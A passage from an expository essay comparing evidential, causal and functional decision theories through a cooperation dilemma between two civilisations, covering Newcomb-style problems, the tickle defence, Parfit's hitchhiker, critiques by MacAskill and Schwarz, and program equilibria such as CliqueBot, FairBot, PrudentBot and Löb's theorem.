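The evidential reasoner weighs the 7 it would give up by compromising against what its choice indicates about the others' choices. Each other civilisation that compromises is worth 2 more to A. With nine others, A should compromise if doing so raises the probability that each of them compromises by more than 7/18, or about 39 percentage points. That requires a strong resemblance between them and A. With a thousand other worlds, run by civilisations that hold the other nine sets of values, the threshold is only 7/2,000, or 0.35 of a percentage point. Oesterheld relies on this effect. If a billion civilisations are each 1% more likely to cooperate given that we do, we can expect ten million more cooperators, and it doesn't matter much that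 free riders also benefit. However, the argument requires a compromise worth making. A plan that gives 3 to each of ten sets of values is easy to imagine, but one that does so for ten thousand sets may not exist.

A must also be able to work out roughly what distant civilisations value, which may not be possible, and some of them will be beyond its help. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, who couldn't exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do could be good or bad for them. The argument depends most on the second premise, that alien minds resemble ours in the relevant way, which is also the hardest to check.

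The argument applies even when A meets a civilisation that could never do anything for it in return. In one of Oesterheld's cases, you lead a civilisation that discovers a far more primitive one, and your advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. Civilisations in this scenario conceal their strength, so you don't know how many are stronger than yours. Sparing the weaker one is evidence that stronger civilisations will spare you.

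The reasoning fails if everyone knows the order of strength. The strongest civilisation has no stronger one to fear, so it attacks. The second strongest foresees this and expects to gain nothing from mercy, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker civilisation in turn. On this account, every civilisation except the strongest is better off if nobody knows which is strongest.

### Evidence that A already has

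Treating acts as evidence seems to lead to bad medical decisions. In a case that Oesterheld takes from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, which the gum helps to prevent. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone is better off chewing, but chewing is a sign of having the gene, so a naive evidential reasoner would refuse the gum to avoid the bad news that they have it.

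The "tickle" defence, which Huttegger credits to the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, is that a thoughtful evidential reasoner would chew. The gene presumably works by producing a craving, and people can notice whether they have one. Someone who has noticed it learns nothing further about the gene from the decision to chew. In the same way, wet grass is no sign of rain if you know that the sprinkler was on. Formally, if T is what you know about your own motives, then

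Pr(state | act and T) = Pr(state | T),

and T "screens off" the act from the state. With the conditional probabilities equal, evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice.

Eells also applied this to Newcomb's problem. He argued that whatever allows the predictor to foresee a rational person's choice must work through that person's beliefs and desires. A chooser who knows these (the "metatickle") already has all the evidence the choice could provide, so should take both boxes.

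The defence therefore stops the theory from giving bad medical advice, but only by giving up its best-known recommendation. It could also remove the theory's recommendation that A cooperate with B. Suppose that B based its forecast on A's archives, military doctrine and record of keeping treaties. A can read these as well as B can. If A concludes from them that B is 70% likely to have cooperated, whatever A now decides, then cooperating has an expected value of 2.1 and defecting 3.1, so A defects if it follows evidential decision theory.

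Brian Skyrms, whose objection Huttegger reconstructs, concluded that evidential deliberation doesn't reliably end in two-boxing. He models deliberation as a gradual shift towards whichever act currently looks better. As someone becomes surer of what they will do, they can learn less from doing it, so the margin between the two conditional probabilities shrinks. Suppose A starts out undecided, with a wide margin. Cooperating looks better, so A leans towards it and the margin narrows. When the margin reaches 1/3, the two acts have equal value and A stops, still unsure what it will do. If A leaned further towards cooperating, defecting would look better and A would shift back.

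Huttegger drops one of the assumptions that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and builds plausible models in which evidential and causal decision theory agree. He accepts that the two theories still conflict in some cases, but claims that they do so only when the chooser expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* raises the separate difficulty that removing the misleading evidence doesn't guarantee that deliberation will settle on the right act. It concedes that, once that evidence is gone, an evidential reasoner does choose correctly by causal standards in problems where the rational act is dominant. Defection is dominant in A's problem, so if A's knowledge of its own motives does screen off its choice, evidential reasoning leads A to defect.

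Oesterheld denies that it does so between like-minded reasoners. The gene influences gum-chewing through a craving, which the chooser can notice before deciding. But two civilisations that work through the same reasoning are linked by its result, which A can't know until it has finished reasoning. A might try to wait until it has all but decided to cooperate, conclude that its choice no longer gives it any evidence about B, and defect at the last moment. But if B has simulated A's deliberation in full, B has also seen that change of plan. So the tickle defence is convincing if B has only read A's archives, and much weaker if B has run a good simulation of A or is very like it.

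### After B's move comes to light

The case for cooperating disappears if A finds out what B has done. Oesterheld illustrates this with a letter game for 20 like-minded players. A player who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and a player who defects keeps $5. Each player receives $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Just before you post your card choosing to cooperate, a postal worker who can predict the players almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice now adds almost nothing to what you know about theirs, so you should defect. You should also defect if you hear that all 19 will cooperate. Oesterheld remarks that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", because if everyone is told such things, nearly everyone defects and ends up poorer.

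News of B's choice can lead A to defect even if the news isn't certain. Let B be a reciprocating predictor with *p* = 0.9, and let A have a spy whose errors are independent of A's choice. If the spy is right 80% of the time and reports that B has cooperated, the probability that B has cooperated is 97% if A cooperates and 31% if A defects. The difference is about twice the 1/3 that A needs in order to cooperate, so A cooperates. A would also cooperate if the spy reported a defection, because the difference would be the same. If the spy is right 99% of the time, a report of cooperation makes the probabilities 99.9% and 92%, so A defects. A switches to defecting when the spy's reliability reaches about 95%.

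In choice (b), A sees that B has cooperated, so A's own choice gives it no further evidence about B's move. The evidential reasoner therefore exploits B, as the causal reasoner does. An evidential A that foresees this would prefer not to see B's move. If it is going to see the move, it will defect whatever it sees, B will probably have predicted this, and A can expect 1.3. If it chooses without looking, it will cooperate and can expect 2.7. It should therefore pay up to 1.4 to avoid looking, which is also the most that a causal A would pay to bind itself before the forecast.

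Evidential decision theory also advises against retaliating in choice (c). A already knows that B has defected, so retaliating can't make the defection any less likely, and A would only lose *k*. This is true even if B defected because it expected A not to retaliate. Only later effects could change the answer. If a third civilisation is watching, and retaliation would reduce its chance of attacking A by *d*, then both evidential and causal reasoning tell A to retaliate when *d* times the damage from such an attack exceeds *k*.

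Oesterheld's case of stronger and weaker civilisations suggests one exception, because A's act may still be evidence about other civilisations after it has stopped being evidence about B. If A exploits a B that has visibly disarmed, A has some reason to expect that stronger civilisations that think like A will exploit A when it disarms in front of them. Whether that outweighs the extra 1 that A gains by exploiting B depends on how likely A is to meet such civilisations and how closely they resemble A. An evidential A that cares only about its payoff from this one encounter has no such reason to hold back.

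## Policy-based theories: choose the rule that a predictor would find in you

Causal and evidential reasoners both defect against a B they have seen cooperate, so an accurate B will seldom cooperate with either of them first. To avoid this, the causal reasoner must bind itself before the forecast, and the evidential reasoner must give up some of its payoff beforehand to avoid seeing B's move. Supporters of policy-based theories hope to do without such precautions. On their view, A should choose the rule for dealing with B that leads to the best outcome, given that B's forecast depends on the rule. A should then follow that rule, even if breaking it would lead to a better outcome by the time A has to act.

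### Repaying a predictor that moved first

Suppose that B in choice (b) is a reciprocating predictor, which cooperates if and only if it predicts that A will cooperate in return. A moves after seeing B's move. A policy must specify what A does if B cooperates and what A does if B defects, so A has four policies to choose from.

| A's policy | If B cooperated | If B defected | Expected payoff | At *p* = 0.9 |
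|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | C | D | 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* | 2.8 |
| Always cooperate | C | C | 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p* | 2.7 |
| Exploit | D | D | 1*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p* | 1.3 |
| Do the opposite of B | D | C | 0*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p* | 0.4 |

"Repay" beats "always cooperate" unless B is infallible, because A defends itself when B has misjudged it. "Repay" beats "exploit" when 1 + 2*p* > 4 − 3*p*, or *p* > 0.6. This threshold is lower than the 2/3 in choice (a) because an A that would repay now gets 1 instead of 0 when B misjudges it. At *p* = 0.9, seeing B's move is worth 0.1 to a policy-based A, whereas an evidential A would give up as much as 1.4 to avoid seeing it.

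Once B has cooperated, causal and evidential reasoners compare only the payoffs still available, 4 and 3. Both have used the observation to rule out the case in which B defected, which is the only case where A loses by being an exploiter. A policy-based reasoner still counts this case, with the weight it had before the observation.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses Parfit's hitchhiker, the best-known example of choice (b), to argue against both older theories. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you agree to withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you reach the city, paying has no further benefit, so a causal reasoner keeps the money. An evidential reasoner keeps it too, because being $1,000 poorer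 would be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert. The policy of paying has an expected loss of $10,990, mostly from the 1% chance that the driver misreads you, compared with $990,000 for the policy of not paying.

The same formula covers the hitchhiker and A. Let *g* be what A gains from B's cooperation if it gives nothing back, and *c* the cost of repaying. A repayer can expect to gain *p*(*g* − *c*) and an exploiter (1 − *p*)*g*, so repaying is the better policy when

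*p* > *g* / (2*g* − *c*).

For A, where *g* is 3 and *c* is 1, the threshold is 0.6. For the hitchhiker it is about 0.50025. If a repayer gives up nearly as much as it gained from the cooperation, the threshold approaches 1, and being a repayer is worthwhile only if the predictor is almost infallible.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. The predictor puts in the million if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see both boxes full. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth $990,010 on average, and a policy of taking it is worth $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that these philosophers are swayed by the vividness of the desert or the ingratitude of cheating a rescuer. If gratitude explains the difference,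 the hitchhiker's payoffs omit something he cares about, and the boxes are the cleaner test.

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000. First, causal and evidential reasoners would both bind themselves to leave it if warned in time, and if it is rational to bind yourself, it should be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Second, a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, but the evidential reasoner does expect this. Third, people who leave the $1,000 almost always find a million beside it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the other two arguments are persuasive because of the third. Parfit had already denied that an act is rational just because it comes from a beneficial disposition, so anyone who agrees with him will find the first argument unconvincing.

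### Choosing the output of a procedure

In his 1969 paper, Nozick challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from medical cases like the chewing-gum problem, where almost everybody accepts the dominance argument. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) answers that they differ even by causal standards. A causal reasoner would want to commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made, but it has no reason to commit to never chewing gum, because no commitment can change a gene.

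Timeless decision theory (TDT) builds this difference into the diagrams that causal theorists use. Yudkowsky adds to them the abstract computation the agent is carrying out, and treats the agent's decision as its output. A good forecast varies with that output, whereas a gene does not. Under TDT, like-minded reasoners cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, as Hofstadter's superrational players do, and an agent need not refuse the gum.

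Functional decision theory (FDT) develops the same idea. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. They say that two systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. If A reasons this way, it assumes, for each choice it considers, that B's model of it made the same choice yesterday when given the same input. A doesn't believe that its decision sends a signal into the past.

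Three probabilities show how the theories differ. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting one variable and changing only what depends on it.

- EDT uses Pr(B cooperates | A cooperates).
- CDT uses Pr(B cooperates | do(A cooperates)).
- FDT uses Pr(B cooperates | do(A's decision procedure outputs C)).

In choice (a), against a B that models A with accuracy *p*, the functional reasoner gets the same figures as the evidential reasoner, 3*p* and 4 − 3*p*. The two differ once A has seen B's move. The evidential reasoner then discards the cases that don't fit the observation, while the functional reasoner asks what its procedure should output *when given that observation*. If the output were "exploit", a B that modelled A well would probably have foreseen this and defected, and A would have seen something else. So A still counts the case in which B kept its defences,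 even when it can see that B has dismantled them.

### Choosing a policy before looking

Updateless decision theory (UDT) leads to the same result more directly. Before observing anything, A ranks whole policies by expected payoff and picks the best. It then does whatever that policy prescribes for what it sees. The table of four policies shows this kind of calculation. The decision theorist Abram Demski thinks UDT expresses the central idea more clearly than FDT, which he considers an umbrella term for several related theories.

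An agent that compares policies by its earlier beliefs can still respond to what it learns. Its observations determine which act the policy prescribes, though they don't change the weights used to compare policies. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. Judged by their earlier beliefs, he says, they should eat avocado. Demski replies that "eat whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and does better by those same earlier beliefs than always eating avocado.

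To see when the weights matter, suppose B tosses a fair coin. B asks A for 1 if it lands heads, and gives A 10 if it lands tails and B predicted that A would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, so A only loses 1 by paying. But with a perfect predictor, the policy of paying had an expected value of 4.5 before the toss, so an updateless A pays. An A that treated its decision as the output of a procedure, but first discarded every world in which the coin landed tails, would refuse, so treating a decision this way is not enough to make a reasoner updateless.

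FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it doesn't discard those worlds, so it agrees with UDT here and in choice (b). They prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy instead of an act, which they think matters only in certain problems with several agents.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier proposed a theory of this kind decades earlier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "constrained maximiser" considers which acts it would have been best to plan, as well as which act is best now. In Greene's restatement, if following a plan maximises expected utility at one time, the agent should later perform the acts that the plan involves.

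Greene points out that this leaves the earlier time unspecified. The best plan is to repay if plans are evaluated before B's forecast, but to exploit if they are evaluated just after it. The philosopher Edward McClennen evaluates plans at the moment the agent decides on one, but this doesn't help an A that first hears of B after B has moved. The philosopher Christopher Meacham has agents follow the strategy they would have chosen from their initial beliefs, before they had any evidence. Greene doubts that those beliefs would include the probability that A is living before the forecast rather than after it, which on a causal reading determines the best strategy. He suggests that FDT might solve this because it concerns the procedure's output and not the date.

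Gauthier later adopted a weaker rule, on which it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. Repaying still meets this condition, because a repayer ends up with 3, while an A that had never been a repayer would probably have met a defecting B and got 1. The weaker rule no longer endorses carrying out a failed threat, since doing so leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat.

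### How B knows

FDT and EDT already disagree in choice (a), before A has seen anything, if B predicts well without modelling A's reasoning. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. For a similar case involving A, suppose two lineages seeded its part of the galaxy. Descendants of one cooperate 90% of the time, and descendants of the other defect 90% of the time. A doesn't know which it comes from and thinks the two equally likely. B has worked out A's lineage from its biology and cooperates only with descendants of the first.

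For an evidential A, cooperating is a sign of belonging to the cooperative lineage, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.3. For a functional A, its ancestry doesn't depend on what its procedure outputs. The chance that B has cooperated stays at one half, which makes cooperating worth 1.5 and defecting 2.5. (If A knew its lineage, its choice would tell it nothing more about B's, and an evidential A would defect as well.)

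B might use both methods. Suppose it simulates A in a fraction *f* of possible cases, with 95% accuracy, and otherwise goes by lineage. Changing the procedure's output from D to C then raises the probability of B's cooperation by 0.9*f*. If A follows functional decision theory, it cooperates when this increase exceeds 1/3, which requires *f* to be above about 0.37. B's overall track record could therefore be excellent and still give A no reason to cooperate, if B predicts mostly from lineage.

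The source of B's accuracy matters just as much in choice (b). Let *u* be the probability that B cooperates if A's procedure outputs "repay", and *v* the probability if it outputs "exploit". Repaying is worth 1 + 2*u* and exploiting is worth 1 + 3*v*, so A repays only if *u* is more than 1.5 times *v*. If B bases its prediction on A's lineage alone, *u* and *v* are equal, so an A that follows functional decision theory will exploit B's cooperation, though it would repay the same act from a B that had simulated it.

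MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory. Most ways of predicting people don't involve running or representing their decision procedure, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems. Yet the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction. He also objects that the recommendation changes too abruptly. If a mere physical process that affects both the choice and the money were gradually made more complicated until it counted as a predictor, at some point a tiny change would make one-boxing rational under FDT, which he finds very implausible.

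Demski has some sympathy with the complaint about two-boxing, but isn't sure that one should take one box against such a crude predictor. He suggests that even a crude marker may depend slightly on the agent's reasoning. Perhaps 10% of Scots heard a particular fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they decide. If one of them had decided differently, the rest of the 10% might have done so too, and the predictor's statistics would shift a little. If dependence comes in degrees, a gradual change in the predictor can tip A's decision just as unremarkably as a gradual change in *p* can. But A would need to measure the degree of dependence, and nobody has shown how to do that.

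### Acting at a known loss

An A that repays B gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed a paper on the theory for a philosophy journal, calls recommendations to accept such losses "insane". He says that someone who faces ruin unless they pay a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay, because it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

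MacAskill turns the complaint into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs: when you are certain what each act will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. In his example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100, and taking Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in Left that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict you again. Causal and evidential reasoners take Right and pay the $100, but a functional reasoner violates the principle by taking Left.

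A policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is better unless such a death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. Demski argues that someone who objects after seeing the bomb is like a gambler who complains about a bet at excellent odds because he has just lost it. He adds that this reply does not require reasoning about impossible worlds, because Left is part of the best overall strategy in a game with one player and a known chance of error. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* likewise bases the defence on the assumption that the agent and the predictor depend on the same procedure.

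The comparison with gambling doesn't fully answer the objection, because the gambler can't take back his stake, while the person facing the bomb can still choose Right. Another supporter of UDT, in the same discussion as Demski, concedes part of the objection. If the predictor's simulation saw no bomb, it doesn't show how you react to one, and UDT also recommends Right. If it did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A selfish person would then take Right, reasoning that a simulation has nothing to lose but a real person who didn't take Right would burn. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its preferences are over whole histories of the world, in which nobody is marked as "me".

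The same question arises for A in choice (b), since B has to simulate an A that sees B cooperate. A has a reason to repay if it cares how the real A fares, whether or not it is the real one, but a reason to exploit if it cares only about whichever A it happens to be.

Guaranteed Payoffs also makes Bomb look more like repaying B than it is. The person who sees the bomb is in the rare case where the policy failed. An A that sees B cooperate is usually in the case where the policy worked, and has already gained more from it than it would lose by repaying. Under Gauthier's weaker rule, A should repay, because repaying leaves it better off than if it had never been a repayer. The person facing the bomb should take Right, because taking Left would leave them far worse off than if they had never adopted that policy and had simply paid the $100. Accepting this rule means giving up the claim that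 a good policy is always worth following, but the rule keeps most of the intuitive appeal of paying the driver.

### If the procedure had given a different answer

FDT requires an agent to work out what would be true if a fixed procedure, given a fixed input, had a different output. This is mathematically impossible, just as 6288 + 1048 could not fail to equal 7336. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematical reasoning everything follows from a false statement of that kind. By that reasoning, if A's procedure in fact outputs "repay", it is true both that B would have defected if the procedure had output "exploit" and that B would have cooperated. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed. If changing the output for one problem changes it for others, A might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

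Yudkowsky and Soares admit that how to discover these dependencies is perhaps their largest open problem, but they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may well be true. Demski calls the problem grave and would consider it damning if any rival theory avoided it, but he thinks none does. A causal theorist also has to start from an account of what depends on what, and if the physical world is fundamentally mathematical, supposing a different act means supposing different mathematics. He suspects that a robot playing against an exact copy of itself would find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers.

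Schwarz wonders why functional decision theory doesn't use the ordinary supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses this". That supposition is nearly enough for the table of policies, which only requires knowing how often B cooperates with repayers and with exploiters. But an A that follows functional decision theory would then find it harder to tell a simulation from a marker, because being a repayer may be evidence of a cooperative ancestry.

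MacAskill raises a related doubt about whether two physical systems ever run the same procedure as a matter of fact. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If the convention is reversed, it does exactly what ours does. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is right, so whether A should cooperate with a B that has simulated it would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. Under some interpretations, part of an economy might even count as running A's procedure.

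Two civilisations with no common notation would actually face this problem. One reply is that B's conduct determines the interpretation. If B stands down its fleet whenever its simulation ends in a certain state, that state means "repay" for every purpose that matters to A. This works when B acts on the result, but it doesn't explain why two civilisations that reason alike but have never made a forecast should count as running the same procedure.

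### Success as the test

Greene defends policy-based theories without relying on intuitions about cases. He treats a decision problem as a thought experiment in which we can vary either A's act, holding B's forecast fixed, or A's decision theory, letting the forecast change with it. Repaying does better if we vary the theory. Greene favours varying the theory because it seems odd that being rational would hinder people who already have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think.

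He rules out rigged tests, in which a demon kills everyone who holds a certain theory, since poisoning the patients who take a drug wouldn't show that the drug is ineffective. B's test is not rigged. Yudkowsky and Soares confine their claims to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They acknowledge that fairness is hard to define precisely. A game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a functional reasoner looks unfair to functional reasoners, although its rules refer only to behaviour.

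Schwarz objects that this notion of fairness favours FDT from the start. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair in that sense, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz accepts that selfish functional reasoners often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is to put agents in a wide range of situations, however those situations came about, and see which agent gets more in each one. For example, when B has already cooperated, an exploiter gets 4 and a repayer gets 3.

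In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal reasoner seems to do badly by any measure. Death, who perfectly predicts where you will be, is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. A functional reasoner stays and saves the money. A causal reasoner prefers whichever city it doesn't expect to be in, and on one account it settles at a 50.05% probability of staying. Someone then offers it a truly random coin for $1. Death can't foresee how the coin will land, so using it would give the reasoner an even chance of surviving. The causal reasoner declines because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice, and so already rates its chances at about half. Greene agrees that a successful theory would recommend buying the coin, but suggests that a causal theorist might also recommend it if the choice is described as one between a predictable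 tie-breaker and an unpredictable one. A civilisation hiding its fleet from an accurate predictor would face the same choice.

But Greene's experiment supports only part of what FDT recommends. It begins when the agent can first adopt a decision theory, and Greene says that if the prediction came before the agent was born, we would be testing whatever produced the agent, not its rationality. So if B made its forecast before A existed as a civilisation, repaying would not count in A's favour on Greene's test, though FDT would still recommend it if the forecast was good enough.

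FDT can give strange advice, as in Schwarz's Procreation case. I am deciding whether to have a child, which would make my life miserable. My father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, I might well not exist, and I would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that I have the child, and people who follow it end up with worse lives than causal reasoners do. Schwarz would rather build successful agents by changing what they care about. A causal reasoner who values its partner's welfare will cooperate without any new theory of rationality. That may be good advice for whoever designs a civilisation, but it changes A's payoffs and so doesn't solve the original problem.

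Later contributions have mostly repeated the standoff. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations, and that those it supposedly gives are extremely implausible. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes reading these theories as accounts of commitment. Much of the conflict then disappears, because causal theorists already agree that A should bind itself to repay if it can do so before B's forecast. The two sides still disagree about whether A should repay if it never bound itself and now sees that B has cooperated.

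## Game theory: prediction as part of the game

Philosophers who argue about whether A should respond to B in kind usually assume that B foresaw A's conduct. Many game theorists would first ask how B could foresee it. If B has read A's archives, or can inspect the machinery that controls A's fleet, that access belongs in the rules of the game alongside the payoffs. Once the rules state who can see what, and when, it is enough to look for a Nash equilibrium, and no new theory of rational choice is needed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side can do better by changing only its own.

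In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even if B can predict A's move, because B's best response is to defect whatever A does. Prediction helps only if A can see that B will answer cooperation with cooperation and B can't go back on this. Newcomb's problem gives the predictor a fixed rule for using its forecast without explaining why it follows that rule, whereas in game theory B has to choose the rule, and the choice must serve B's interests.

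### Binmore's objection

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects to arguments that skip this step. Gauthier's constrained maximisers cooperate because each can recognise the other's disposition, and the economist Robert Frank argued that people's involuntary facial expressions reveal their dispositions. Binmore calls this reasoning the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. It assumes that rational players can fix in advance how they will behave, and that others can reliably tell when they have.

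Both assumptions need justification. If B cooperates with any civilisation that looks trustworthy, A does best by looking trustworthy and defecting, for a payoff of 4. B should then stop treating a trustworthy appearance as evidence. Anyone who claims that A's disposition is visible has to explain what stops A from faking it.

Binmore also suggested a way to make transparency part of the game's rules. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues quote a 1987 passage in which he models the players as computing machines that exchange the code numbers of their programs before play. In the same passage, he compares players who assume that everyone reasons as they do to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. The comparison counts against Hofstadter's superrational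 players, who cooperate because they assume that others reason as they do. Binmore still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other theorists have used the exchange of programs to show how cooperation can be an equilibrium.

### Programs that read each other

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the framework that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz set out in 2004, and uses the same payoff table as the one for A and B. Each side submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. The program receives the text of the other side's program and then outputs C or D. A "program" could be anything that determines a civilisation's conduct and that the other side can inspect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts company bylaws and governmental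 constitutions as examples. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, where the strategies are programs.

The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that compares texts:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

If both sides submit this program, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program detects the difference and defects, so A gets at most 1. The same holds for B, so neither side gains by switching.

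A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because B's program reads A's, which makes A's choice of program one of the causes of B's move. A has the same kind of reason to submit a cooperative program as it had to bind itself before B's forecast. The program game also explains why B would reciprocate. If B submitted a program that always defects, A's program would defect too, and B would get 1.

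However, the program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so LaVictoire and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Howard and McAfee each invented it in the 1980s, one writing in BASIC and the other in the language of recursion theory. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that these two versions would have defected against each other. Civilisations from different planets would never submit identical texts unless they had already agreed on one. A could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would have to think of each one in advance.

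It would be better to judge a program by what it does. The obvious way for A to do this is to run B's program on A's own and see which move it returns. But if B's program uses the same method, A's simulation of B has to simulate A, which has to simulate B, and so on, and neither program ever produces a move. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the person choosing the boxes isn't trying to simulate the predictor.

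### Cooperating on a proof

One solution is to prove something about the other program instead of running it. LaVictoire and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which uses the standard formal system for arithmetic to look for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. (Logicians can code statements about programs as statements about numbers.) FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects if not. If this system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

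When two FairBots meet, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Without the theorem, the outcome is hard to guess, because it seems just as consistent that neither finds a proof and both defect.

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S. This doesn't make every statement provable, because a formal system can't in general prove that whatever it can prove is true.

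The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L constructed to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove "if L is provable, then S". It can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two it can prove S, and we supposed that if S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, then S. This is equivalent to L, so we have now proved L, and S follows.

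To apply the theorem, let X be the statement that A's FairBot cooperates with B's, and Y the statement that B's FairBot cooperates with A's.

1. If X is provable, B's FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so Y is true. Anyone can see this by reading B's program.
2. If Y is provable, X is true for the same reason.
3. A proof of "X and Y" would contain a proof of X and a proof of Y. So if "X and Y" is provable, steps 1 and 2 make both statements true.
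4. Arithmetic can prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "X and Y".
5. Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate.

The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do FairBots that use different formal systems, provided the systems have enough logic in common. No real machine could search all possible proofs, but the result also holds for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is large enough.

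Where a program places the burden of proof can determine whether it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues compare a strict program, a length-limited FairBot that defects unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will cooperate, with a lenient one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect. The lenient program does badly, although a civilisation that wanted to give strangers the benefit of the doubt might prefer it. Two strict programs cooperate with each other, but two lenient programs both defect, because each finds a proof that the other will. In the paper's formal system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns the strict program into the lenient one, so a proof that two strict programs cooperate becomes a proof that two lenient programs defect.

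When a strict program meets a lenient one, exchanging cooperation and defection gives the same match with the two programs' positions reversed, so they must make opposite moves. The strict program never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while the lenient program cooperates. With A's and B's payoffs, the strict program gets 4 and the lenient one gets 0. With this result, Duclaux and colleagues settled, for their formal system, a question that earlier work had left open.

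FairBot also misses a gain when it meets a program that cooperates with everybody, because it cooperates and gets 3 when it could have defected and got 4. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system, because it has to show that some search for a proof will fail. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates.

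They defend this with the example of a cold. You would rather not infect your friends, but the virus "could" mutate and put you in hospital, and you can write down payoffs that make this a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Nobody would spread the cold to repay the virus. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutated accordingly. On this view, A should repay B's cooperation only if B would have defected against a civilisation that wasn't going to repay it.

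### Cooperating on a simulation

Oesterheld's way out keeps the simulation but makes sure that it ends. The program does the following:

- With a small probability *e*, cooperate without looking at the other program.
- Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and copy its move.

When two copies meet, A's program usually simulates B's, which usually simulates A's, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program simulating it copies that move, and so does each program further up the chain, until the real programs cooperate too. With *e* = 0.01, the chain is 99 simulations long on average.

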